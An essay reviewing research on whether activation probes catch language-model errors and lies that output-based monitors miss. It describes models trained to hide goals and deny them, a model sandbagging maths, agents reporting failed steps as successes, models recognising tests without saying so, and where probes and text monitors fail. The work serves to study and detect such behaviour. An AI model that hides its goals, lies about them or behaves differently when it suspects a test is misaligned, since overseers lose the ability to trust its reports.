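An operator can usually run a probe alongside checks on the outputs. The probe's value then depends on how many errors it catches that the operator's other checks would miss, and the operator can't tell this from the probe's score alone.

### Why overlap matters

Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, of which a text check catches 700 and a probe catches 600. If the probe's catches are independent of the text check's, it also catches 60% of the 300 errors that the check misses, which is 180, and the total rises to 880. But both monitors may be detecting much the same thing, such as hard questions. If only 30 of the probe's catches are new, the total is 730, even though the probe's recall is still 60%.

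A weaker probe can add more. If it catches only 200 errors, but all of them are among the 300 the text check misses, the total rises to 900.

Combining monitors can also add false alarms. Suppose the text check and the probe each wrongly flag 450 of the 9,000 correct answers. Flagging every answer that either one flags could produce up to 900 false alarms. If the operator instead lowered the text check's threshold until it alone raised 900 false alarms, it might catch 750 errors, more than the 730 the two monitors catch together. A fair test therefore compares the best combination of the two monitors with the best use of the text check alone.

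Many papers report only a probe's standalone score, which can be very high but doesn't show how much the probe adds to output checks. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on three models reach an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions, while two methods based on repeated sampling perform at chance. But a control that only compares wording scored 0.98 on the same dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that using prewritten answers, as HaluEval does, inflates AUROCs by up to 0.43. A probe that scores 0.997 on such a test may add very little to a text classifier trained on the same examples.

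The *OpenHalDet* benchmark, by Li, Fang and colleagues, also ranks detectors by their standalone scores. It runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, and the averages for the three levels of access are close. On Llama-3.2-3B, black-box detectors average 0.661, grey-box detectors 0.665 and white-box detectors 0.659. On Qwen3-8B, the averages are 0.606, 0.646 and 0.650. The best white-box detectors, however, outscore the best of the other two kinds. For question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, the best black-box detector scores 0.737, the best grey-box detector 0.760 and the best white-box detector 0.820. On tool use, the best scores are 0.788, 0.832 and 0.932.

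This ranking reflects differences in training as well as access. The leading white-box detectors train on labelled answers to 60% of each dataset, while the black-box and grey-box detectors train on none. The benchmark's overview lists MIND, one of the leaders, as unsupervised, but the benchmark's version also trains on the labels. EigenScore, a white-box detector that needs no training, scores 0.620 on the same question-answering task, well below the best grey-box detector, which just measures how improbable the answer was under the model's own probabilities. Labels don't guarantee a good score, but detectors without them couldn't learn how best to combine several signals. The benchmark also doesn't combine detectors from different access levels, so it can't measure how much activations add to outputs.

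### A baseline built from all the outputs

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the added value directly. They trained one monitor on a model's outputs and another on the same outputs plus its activations, and took the difference:

Δ_H = AUROC(S* + H) − AUROC(S*)

Here S* is the monitor that combines the outputs, H is the probe's score, and Δ_H is the value the activations add. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks.

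In the first task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to give its identifier in a public catalogue, such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting. A response counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. Answering CWE-89 for cross-site scripting would count as correct, because CWE-89 is a real entry, though for a different weakness. Qwen gave 8,664 usable responses, 8% of them wrong. The second task is a multiple-choice exam with about 1,750 questions, of which Qwen got 18% wrong.

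Li, Ma and Wang sorted the outputs into five blocks and trained a separate classifier on each. The table shows how well each classifier detects Qwen's errors.

| Block | Identifiers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which identifier or letter the model gave | 0.983 | 0.488 |
| Surface form, such as length and format | 0.666 | 0.533 |
| Text of the response or chosen option | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and agreement among samples | 0.802 | 0.826 |
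| Prompt | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| All five combined | 0.989 | 0.820 |

They combined the blocks by stacking. Each block's classifier reduces the block's information to one score per response, and a second classifier learns how much weight to give each score. They trained the second classifier on scores for responses that the first classifiers had not trained on. Otherwise it would learn to give the most weight to whichever block's classifier had best memorised its training data. The monitor with activations uses the same five scores as the monitor without them, plus one from a probe, so any difference between the two monitors comes from that sixth score.

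Feeding activations and output features to a single classifier can leave the output features with almost no influence. Jan Kirin reports making this mistake in earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Kirin had compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of output features, and in one test the output features ended up with only 0.011% of the weight. The "combined" probe was in effect an activation probe, so comparing it with the baseline did not measure what activations add to the outputs.

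These are the main results, with 95% confidence intervals for the gain.

| Model and task | Outputs | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

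Activations helped in all four cases, but the probes with the highest standalone scores added the least. Qwen's probe scored 0.94 on identifiers but added less than 0.002, while on multiple choice it scored 0.83 and added about 0.03.

The gain on multiple choice is large enough to be useful. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.8198 catches about 50% of errors at a false-positive rate of 10%, and one with 0.8487 catches about 57%. The second monitor would catch about 20 more of Qwen's 318 errors with no extra false alarms.

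The gain on identifiers is small partly because there was little room for improvement. Even a perfect monitor could have added only 0.0111 to Qwen's baseline. Adding activations closed 14% of the gap to a perfect score for both models on identifiers and 16% for Qwen on multiple choice, so activations may have helped about equally on both tasks. The identifier percentages are very uncertain, though, with intervals from about 5% to 25%.

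The identifier task is also unusually easy for a monitor. Qwen's errors involved only 238 invented identifiers, many of which appeared in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could memorise them. In practice, nobody needs a monitor for this task, because a catalogue lookup shows whether an identifier exists.

Li, Ma and Wang wanted to test on identifiers that were absent from training, but they couldn't split the data that way because shared prompts or identifiers linked 99% of the responses. Instead, they split the identifiers into five groups and tested on each group in turn, changing the labels to match. The baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285, about the same as on multiple choice. But in a different split, which kept only the invented identifiers from appearing in both the training and test data, they could not show that the full monitor was better than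 the answer-identity block alone.

A better probe did not add much more. When the researchers turned each identifier into a statement that the identifier exists and probed the activations for that statement, the probe's score on Qwen rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its gain over the outputs alone rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. The type of probe mattered more on multiple choice, where the linear probe added 0.0289 and a small neural network added just 0.0045, with an interval that included zero.

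### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

The gain from adding activations depends as much on the baseline as on the probe. Li, Ma and Wang showed this by removing the group of features that contains token probabilities and agreement among samples.

| Multiple choice | Outputs | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all five blocks | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Qwen, without that block | 0.568 | 0.825 | 0.257 |
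| Llama, all five blocks | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama, without that block | 0.560 | 0.782 | 0.222 |

For Qwen, the same probe appears to add nine times as much, although the resulting monitor is worse. The probe's apparent contribution now includes information that the token probabilities would have supplied.

A less obvious omission was that the original text block contained only the option the model chose, not its full response. This made little difference for Qwen, whose typical response was a single letter, but Llama's was an explanation of nearly 900 characters. Adding the full response raised Llama's baseline from 0.7465 to 0.7689 and left the combined monitor almost unchanged, at 0.8075. The gain from activations fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515), so about a third of what they had seemed to add could be obtained from the explanation.

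The remaining gain may still overstate what activations add, because the baseline doesn't include a language model that knows the subject. Its text features are counts of words and word fragments, and a classifier can't learn cybersecurity from those counts on about 1,400 questions. The text of the chosen option detected errors barely better than chance. Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuned language model, which could draw on its own knowledge, scored between 0.85 and 0.89 on other models' answers to a different multiple-choice exam. Li, Ma and Wang show that activations add something to token probabilities, agreement among samples and a crude text classifier, but it remains untested on these tasks whether activations add anything to a separate model that knows the subject.

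Kirin's experiments show how quickly a gain can shrink. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped transformer that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Its task is to say whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. All figures below are for the 48-token probe, which reads the start of the model's reasoning.

| Questions and baseline | Baseline | With activations | Gain |
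|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The question features include the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. Adding them cut the apparent gain by about two-thirds, to a level that counts as unresolved under the plan Kirin fixed in advance. That classification is fragile, because the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 versions when Kirin varied an arbitrary detail of how the data were split.

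The question features may not account for the whole drop between the last two rows, because Kirin also corrected the method of combining features between those rows. The baseline is also too strong in one respect, because its features include which option is correct, and a real monitor would not have this information. Kirin included it because the activations at that point contain information about the correct option.

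The gain disappeared once the model had finished several answers to each question. Kirin built a baseline from the length, probability and entropy of each answer, the number of other answers that agreed with it, and the question features. Kirin scored each monitor by the error rate among the answers it accepted, averaged over every possible cut-off. Adding the early probe to the baseline changed this average by −0.0004 on the logic questions and +0.0004 on school mathematics, and both intervals included zero.

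The probe picked up some information about errors that agreement between samples can't reveal. Of the 1,855 logic answers that matched all the other usable samples, 36 were wrong, and the probe distinguished them from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.69. These errors were too few, and the signal too weak, to improve the overall result. The comparison also favours the baseline, which used finished answers, while the probe used only the first 48 tokens.

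A probe that read everything up to the line where the model gives its final answer added more. On 680 logic questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.652, for a baseline of length and token confidence, to 0.763. The gain held when Kirin added proof depth and prompt length to the baseline. But on 599 fresh questions, the gain over this fuller baseline was only 0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098. In one set, more than half of the parseable answers had stated the correct conclusion before the point where the probe stopped reading, so the probe may partly have been evaluating a stated answer rather than predicting one.

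### A probe that ties with entropy

A single output measure can be hard to beat if researchers give it the same training as the probe. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Confidence Without Cause*, using a failure that a single answer doesn't show. They wrote sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and used a program to prove that the detail can't affect the answer. One set asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer for all four floor areas, but it assigned that answer a probability 2.8 times as high for the smallest floor as for the largest.

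The researchers called a set sensitive if changing the detail cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. They then tried to predict which of 135 sets were sensitive before the model answered. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier given only the prompt's words scored 0.651, one given the model's written reasoning scored 0.599, and a language model used as a judge scored 0.480.

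A classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities came closer to the probe, with an AUROC of 0.727. Mishra and colleagues compared the two by repeatedly drawing random samples of the problem sets and scoring both monitors on each sample. The probe led by 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it was not clearly better. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the entropy classifier caught 25 of the 70 sensitive sets and the probe caught 20.

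The interval includes a lead of 0.14 for the probe, which would matter a great deal, so this result doesn't show that the two are equally good. If the true lead were 0.033, researchers would need about 1,400 problem sets for an interval of this kind to exclude zero.

Mishra and colleagues also added activations to a baseline that combined nine output measures, which raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 (interval −0.001 to 0.137). But the combined baseline was worse than entropy alone, presumably because nine measures are too many to weight reliably with so few examples. Compared with entropy alone, the gain would be 0.045. To avoid this problem, Li, Ma and Wang checked that their combined baseline was at most 0.02 worse than its best part before they interpreted any gain. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline passed, though it was 0.006 worse than its token-probability block.

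The sensitivity task may favour entropy, because the researchers defined the failure by changes in the model's output probabilities. An error that the model makes with steady confidence would be harder to detect with entropy, and perhaps with the probe too.

### How much reaches the token probabilities

Activations can add only a little to token probabilities if most of the information relevant to an answer already reaches those probabilities. Fedzechkina and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. Besides asking models about coloured shapes, they blurred the images or added noise, which often made the models answer "no" when the object was there. The amount of noise is therefore more closely related to errors than the colour of a sphere is.

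The researchers predicted the noise level from different stages of Qwen3-VL-8B's computation and measured the average squared error, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1.00. Activations gave an error of 0.01. The top two logits gave 0.78, but the top 30 to 40 gave 0.08. Even when the researchers hid all but the 20 highest logits for each answer, the error was only 0.08 to 0.09.

Information that had no bearing on the answer was harder to recover from the logits. When the question was about something else, the researchers could tell from the activations whether an ordinary photograph contained a person, with an accuracy of 0.94. They needed several hundred logits to match this. With the 20-logit limit, accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.58, hardly better than guessing.

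If errors in text answers behave like noise in images, a monitor that uses many logits should recover most of the information a probe does. Monitors usually reduce the logits to one or two summary numbers, such as entropy, and lose much of this information. Li, Ma and Wang's multiple-choice baseline uses four such summaries of the probabilities and two measures of agreement among samples, so part of the gain they attribute to activations might be available from the full logits. But Fedzechkina and colleagues did not train probes to predict whether the models' answers were correct, and a signal such as weak recall of a fact may reach the logits less readily than noise does.

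### What would settle the question

McKenzie and colleagues' probes matched mid-sized text monitors with a tiny fraction of the computation. They consider it an open question whether access to activations has advantages beyond this saving. Answering it requires better reporting and a stronger baseline.

Li, Ma and Wang recommend reporting the scores of the outputs, the probe and the combination, the gain, and which outputs the baseline includes. Researchers should also report an interval for the gain from a paired test, in which both monitors score the same answers. Because operators choose a threshold, researchers should report how many more errors the combination catches at a false-positive rate operators could accept. An AUROC can hide this difference, as when entropy caught more sensitive problem sets than the probe.

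The baseline should include a large set of logits, the agreement among several sampled answers, and a capable language model that reads the question and the full answer. Every part should get the same labelled examples as the probe. The target model should write the answers, and some test questions should come from subjects absent from training, so that neither monitor can rely on shortcuts in the questions. Probes on a model's own activations have a small lead over outside probes on questions where two models disagree, but that result can't replace such a test because the outside probes were never given an answer.

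No study described here meets all of these conditions, and one that did would also have to be large. Suppose that adding activations changes the verdict on 10% of the errors, so that some are newly caught and others newly missed. With 318 errors, as in Qwen's multiple-choice test, the change in recall would be uncertain by up to about 3.5 percentage points either way. With 2,000 errors, the uncertainty would be about 1.4 points. Researchers could then decide in advance on the smallest gain that would justify obtaining activations, say two points. If the uncertainty interval around the measured gain lay wholly above two points, and this held across several models and tasks, it would show that activations catch errors that a full set of output checks misses. Cost and speed would be the main remaining reasons to use a probe if the interval lay wholly below two points.

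Repeating the test with increasingly strong outside readers would be even more informative. If the gain shrank towards zero as the readers improved, the probe would have been finding errors that a sufficiently knowledgeable reader could also find from the text. If the gain levelled off well above zero, even with readers that know far more than the target model, that would be good evidence that the activations contain information missing from the outputs.

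## Failures that the text cannot show

An outside reader who knows more can catch more factual errors, because "New Haven is the capital of Connecticut" is false whoever writes it. But the truth of some statements depends on which model makes them. Suppose two models both write "I have no hidden goal", but one of them learned in training to promote a company's products and deny doing so. Only that model is lying. A text monitor receives the same words from both, so it must give them the same alarm score. Over many such pairs, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, counting ties as half, however capable the monitor is. The two models have different weights, so their activations can differ.

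This argument applies only to statements about the model itself, such as what it wants or why it chose an answer, and not to ordinary factual mistakes. It also assumes that the monitor sees only one conversation. Someone who asked the first model for shopping advice a few dozen times could find the bias from the text alone. Finally, the argument shows only that activations could reveal the lie, and experiments are needed to determine whether a probe can find it.

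### The same denial from two models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They call a knowing falsehood contextual if the conversation contains clear evidence against it, as when a tool reports a failed test and the model tells the user that the test passed. The others are introspective, and labelling them requires knowing something about the model, such as how its developers trained it.

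Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label, so the researchers used them for training and tested whether the probes also worked on introspective ones. They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. About three-quarters of these add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing exchange. Both "Yes" and "No" replies appear after both honest and deceptive answers, so the reply alone doesn't reveal the label.

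Their most flexible probe, which they call axial, is a small transformer. It reads activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange. To score a conversation, the researchers append "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in each reply in turn, and take the difference:

contrast = probe score with "Yes." − probe score with "No."

The subtraction removes anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

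The test used eight versions of the model Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), and Hollinsworth and colleagues made the eighth. For each version, they trained a probe on the general collection of conversations, then tested whether it could tell the model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of the other versions' goals. They kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden goal, and removed that reasoning before running the probe.

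They also tried a score that needs no activations. It uses the probabilities the model itself assigns to the two replies to the follow-up question:

self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

The table gives the results for both methods, with recall measured at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall | Self-report recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
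| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Overpraises the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
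| Promotes a cloud provider, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal lies about a hidden goal, because the probe's training conversations came from other settings. But when few false alarms were allowed, the median recall was 40%, so the probe would usually miss most of the lies.

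Within each model, the lies and the honest denials concern different goals, so a probe that scores some topics higher than others could seem better or worse at detecting lies than it is. To control for topic, Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a comparison in which two models deny the same goal but only one has it. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

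### When token probabilities are enough

The models' probabilities did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908, and each method was ahead on four of the eight models. The identical-answers argument therefore applies to a monitor that sees only words, but not necessarily to one with grey-box access to the probabilities. A model that answers that it was truthful may still give "No" a higher probability when it is lying than when it is honest.

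An operator has to ask the follow-up question to get this signal, and the word probabilities of the original reply may be much less informative. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors for four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave the detectors only the reply's text, then added its word probabilities, then added hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. Access to the layer nearest the output was crucial, and deeper layers added little. More access did not always help the detectors catch kinds of lies that were absent from training.

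The self-report score also depends on the model's probabilities revealing its goal even when its answers deny it. A developer who trained a model to deny its goal more firmly might remove the signal from the probabilities while leaving it in the activations. Results from the eight models don't show whether this would happen, because nobody trained them to evade either detector.

### Why earlier probes did worse

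Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute had much less success with the same kind of model. They argue that many earlier tests of lie detectors are hard to interpret because the models may not have been lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it without representing it as false. They therefore trained 13 models to reason explicitly about a hidden behaviour and deny it in their answers, and kept only the lies where the reasoning showed that the model believed otherwise.

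One of their detectors follows the deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Another, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no reply to the question of whether it lied. A third uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. All three worked well when a prompt told the model to lie, but much less well on the trained models. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing gives 0.5.

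| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe these probes as ineffective, which is too strong for the Did-You-Lie probe. Much of the earlier probe's drop in performance comes from its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies and which did not suit the new conversations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the probe's AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. But its ranking also got worse, since its AUROC on prompted lies had been 0.91.

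A language model that read the target model's written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that this result partly reflects their selection of lies whose reasoning revealed the target model's belief.

On the seven models that both studies used, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 for their axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Part of the improvement comes from combining layers and tokens. When they trained ordinary linear probes on their own conversations, one layer at a time, the medians across the four deeper layers were only 0.74 to 0.86. The rest could come from the larger and more varied training data, but the studies also used different test questions and partly different base models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate these effects.

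Other evidence suggests that a probe may need varied training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that a single general-purpose deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. If different lies leave different traces, a probe trained only on lies about where famous cities are, like the Did-You-Lie probe, could easily miss a lie about a hidden goal.

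The figure of 0.94 is weaker evidence for the identical-answers argument than the scores in the first table, because a text monitor with the same input could have found the goal. To match the earlier study more closely, Hollinsworth and colleagues left in the written reasoning, which contains the goal.

### What the model believes at the time

The probe did worst on the model that gets maths wrong in English, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that this model had learned to reason "I am trained to underperform", whereas others reason "I know the user is male", and the different wording may have made the probe less accurate. The other is that the model may not believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation reminds it of the goal.

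They tested the second explanation by putting an example of the behaviour in the previous turn, so that the model answered a maths question and then denied underperforming. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. As a further check, they used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The maths model was the hardest of the eight for the oracle too, with an AUROC of 0.80.

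This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. A wrong answer in the previous turn may make the goal active in the model again, but it also gives a reader reason to doubt the denial. The probe may have been detecting a contextual falsehood, which is what it was trained on. Even when the researchers left in the reasoning that states the goal, the AUROC was only 0.70. If the probe had failed solely because the goal was no longer active, we would expect the reasoning to help more.

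The Bird Labs model gives a clearer example of a belief that depends on the conversation. One line of its instructions says whether the user is an enterprise or a free customer. The model recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 questions about graphics processors from enterprise customers, and never to free customers. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of these denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free customers.

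Hollinsworth and colleagues interpret this in terms of personas, the different characters a model can adopt in different conversations. Their training kept the model's behaviour with free customers close to the original model's, so in those conversations it may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is correct not to flag the model's denial as a lie, but an auditor who tested only the free version would see nothing suspicious in the recommendations or activations and could miss the hidden goal.

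### Cases where another reader could tell

Two of Hollinsworth and colleagues' other tests also depend on what the model believes, but the text isn't equally silent in them.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions and kept those it answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then told the model that the answer key marked a certain option as correct. The model sometimes switched to that option and argued for it without mentioning the key. The researchers asked the model, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", and filled in "Yes" as its reply. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the axial probe and the self-report score detected the false replies almost perfectly.

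Detecting that a hint swayed a model's answer is closer to ordinary error monitoring than detecting a hidden goal is, because the model gives an answer it would otherwise have rejected. But a reader who knows the subject could often guess what happened. If the right answer is C and the model argues for D after a hint, the hint is the obvious explanation.

In the other test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes falsely. All four types of probe detected the false answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The self-report score was less reliable, ranging from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by judging the text of each answer, so only a reader trained to repeat the same claims would miss these falsehoods. An operator without access to any other reader would need the probe, but others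 could check the answers with a different company's model.

Probes had only a small advantage in AUROC when monitoring agents' actions, which are visible in the text. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe scored 0.987, and the strongest text monitor without access to the agent's reasoning scored 0.977. But with false alarms limited to 1%, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the unauthorised steps by the agent Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 did.

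Other comparisons of black-box and white-box monitoring have given mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Parrack and colleagues (2025) found probes at least as effective as black-box monitors on many tasks, but they also cite an auditing study in which white-box methods gave no improvement.

### Evidence that the output ignores

A model can also have evidence of a failure in its input and act as if it had succeeded. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) studies this in decision models, which choose an agent's next action from a list, given the user's goal, a record of the agent's past actions and a description of the current state. In one example, the agent has turned on the Wi-Fi according to the record, but the screen description reads "Wi-Fi toggle: Off". The decision model gave a probability of 0.65 to stopping because the task was done. A probe on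 its activations gave a probability of 0.00 that the step had worked.

The researchers built matched cases from phone screens, household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They varied whether the last action had worked and whether it was recorded as a success. When an action had failed but was recorded as a success, the models still stopped, moved on or bought the item in 53% to 100% of cases.

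The table gives AUROCs for detecting whether the step had worked. The first two columns show the range across three open models. The last column is for a classifier that takes only the text as input and uses no language model.

| Setting | Model's output score | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone screens | 0.63–0.69 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.55–0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

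The perfect scores do not require activations. In ALFWorld, for example, a failed command produces the words "Nothing happens", which any text classifier can learn to recognise. The phone results are more interesting, but their text classifier only counts words and pairs of words, so it can't infer that the toggle should be on when the user wanted Wi-Fi. A capable language model could make that comparison, so even the phone results don't show that the failure is missing from the text, only that the model's output score is a poor guide to evidence the model has already processed.

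To find out why, the researchers copied activations from one run into a matched run at the point of decision and measured how much of the difference in output each copy restored. In a 32-layer model working from phone screens, copying layer 24 restored 60% of the effect of what the screen showed, but only 25% of the effect of the claim in the record. Copying layer 30 restored 62% of the claim's effect. The record therefore gains most of its influence late in the computation, after a probe on a middle layer can already detect the failure.

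The researchers used such a probe to block decisions that depended on a failed step. They tested it with live agents in ALFWorld and WebShop, where they made 30% of the relevant actions fail silently. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

| Check on the decision | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Ask the model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
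| Probe | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |
| Block at random, about as often as the probe | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |

Asking the decision model a second question did as well as the probe in two of the three settings. In ALFWorld, even random blocking achieved most of the gain, because most of the checked steps had failed and retrying them was usually right. The probe's clearest advantage was in WebShop, but the live comparison there did not include a text classifier, although one had detected every failure in the matched cases.

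Fine-tuning can also make such failures detectable from the output. After the researchers trained one decision model on matched phone cases, the AUROC of its output score for detecting failures claimed as successes rose from 0.50 to 0.84. Probing the original model had given an AUROC of 0.74.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on, so it is little help when nobody knows what to look for. Researchers at Anthropic developed a more open-ended method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. They make two copies of the target model. One copy receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it in English, z. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the average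 error:

error = ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

The method needs no labels for what the vector means. The researchers first train the copies on summaries of text, because the descriptions are nonsense without this step.

Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers used a method that describes a model's activations in words to check whether the model recognised tests without saying so. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one simulated scenario, the model's response never questioned whether the situation was real, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

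For a systematic count, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and marked the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were marked as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its output. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

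A text monitor can often tell that a question comes from a test, but not whether the target model has recognised this. Nobody can observe that recognition directly, so the researchers checked whether their measure of it moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

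*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these checks show some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they don't show that any particular sentence about that state is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found that the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has read. On one evaluation, the measure also detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens of a long response. The researchers didn't compare the method with asking the model whether it was being tested, though they suggest this might also work.

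A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation vector without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. A probe is therefore probably the better choice for an operator who already knows which error to look for and has labelled examples of it.

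In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal things that the text does not. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was almost always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and did far better than Qwen did with either source. The information was therefore in the text, but Qwen could not report it when asked.

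Another of their tests is closer to monitoring for errors. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that depended on a broken tool, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as made up. Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare versions of the method because its results varied too much between training runs. A text monitor with access to the failed tool call could also flag the invented result as suspect. The activations might help show whether the model invented it knowingly or made an honest mistake.

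## Whether a probe keeps working on new questions and longer reasoning

A probe that detects errors well in a test can do much worse in use, even if nobody changes the target model. Training fixes w and b in the probe's score, w·h + b, but the activations h depend on what people ask. Suppose questions on a new topic add the same vector c to every activation, which moves every score by w·c. If w·c is 1.5, an answer that would have scored −1 (an estimated 27% chance of being wrong) now scores 0.5 (62%). The answers keep the same ranking, but the old threshold flags too many of them. The failure is worse if errors on the new topic move the activations almost at right angles to w, because then no threshold will help. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest this can happen between subjects.

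### New topics and formats

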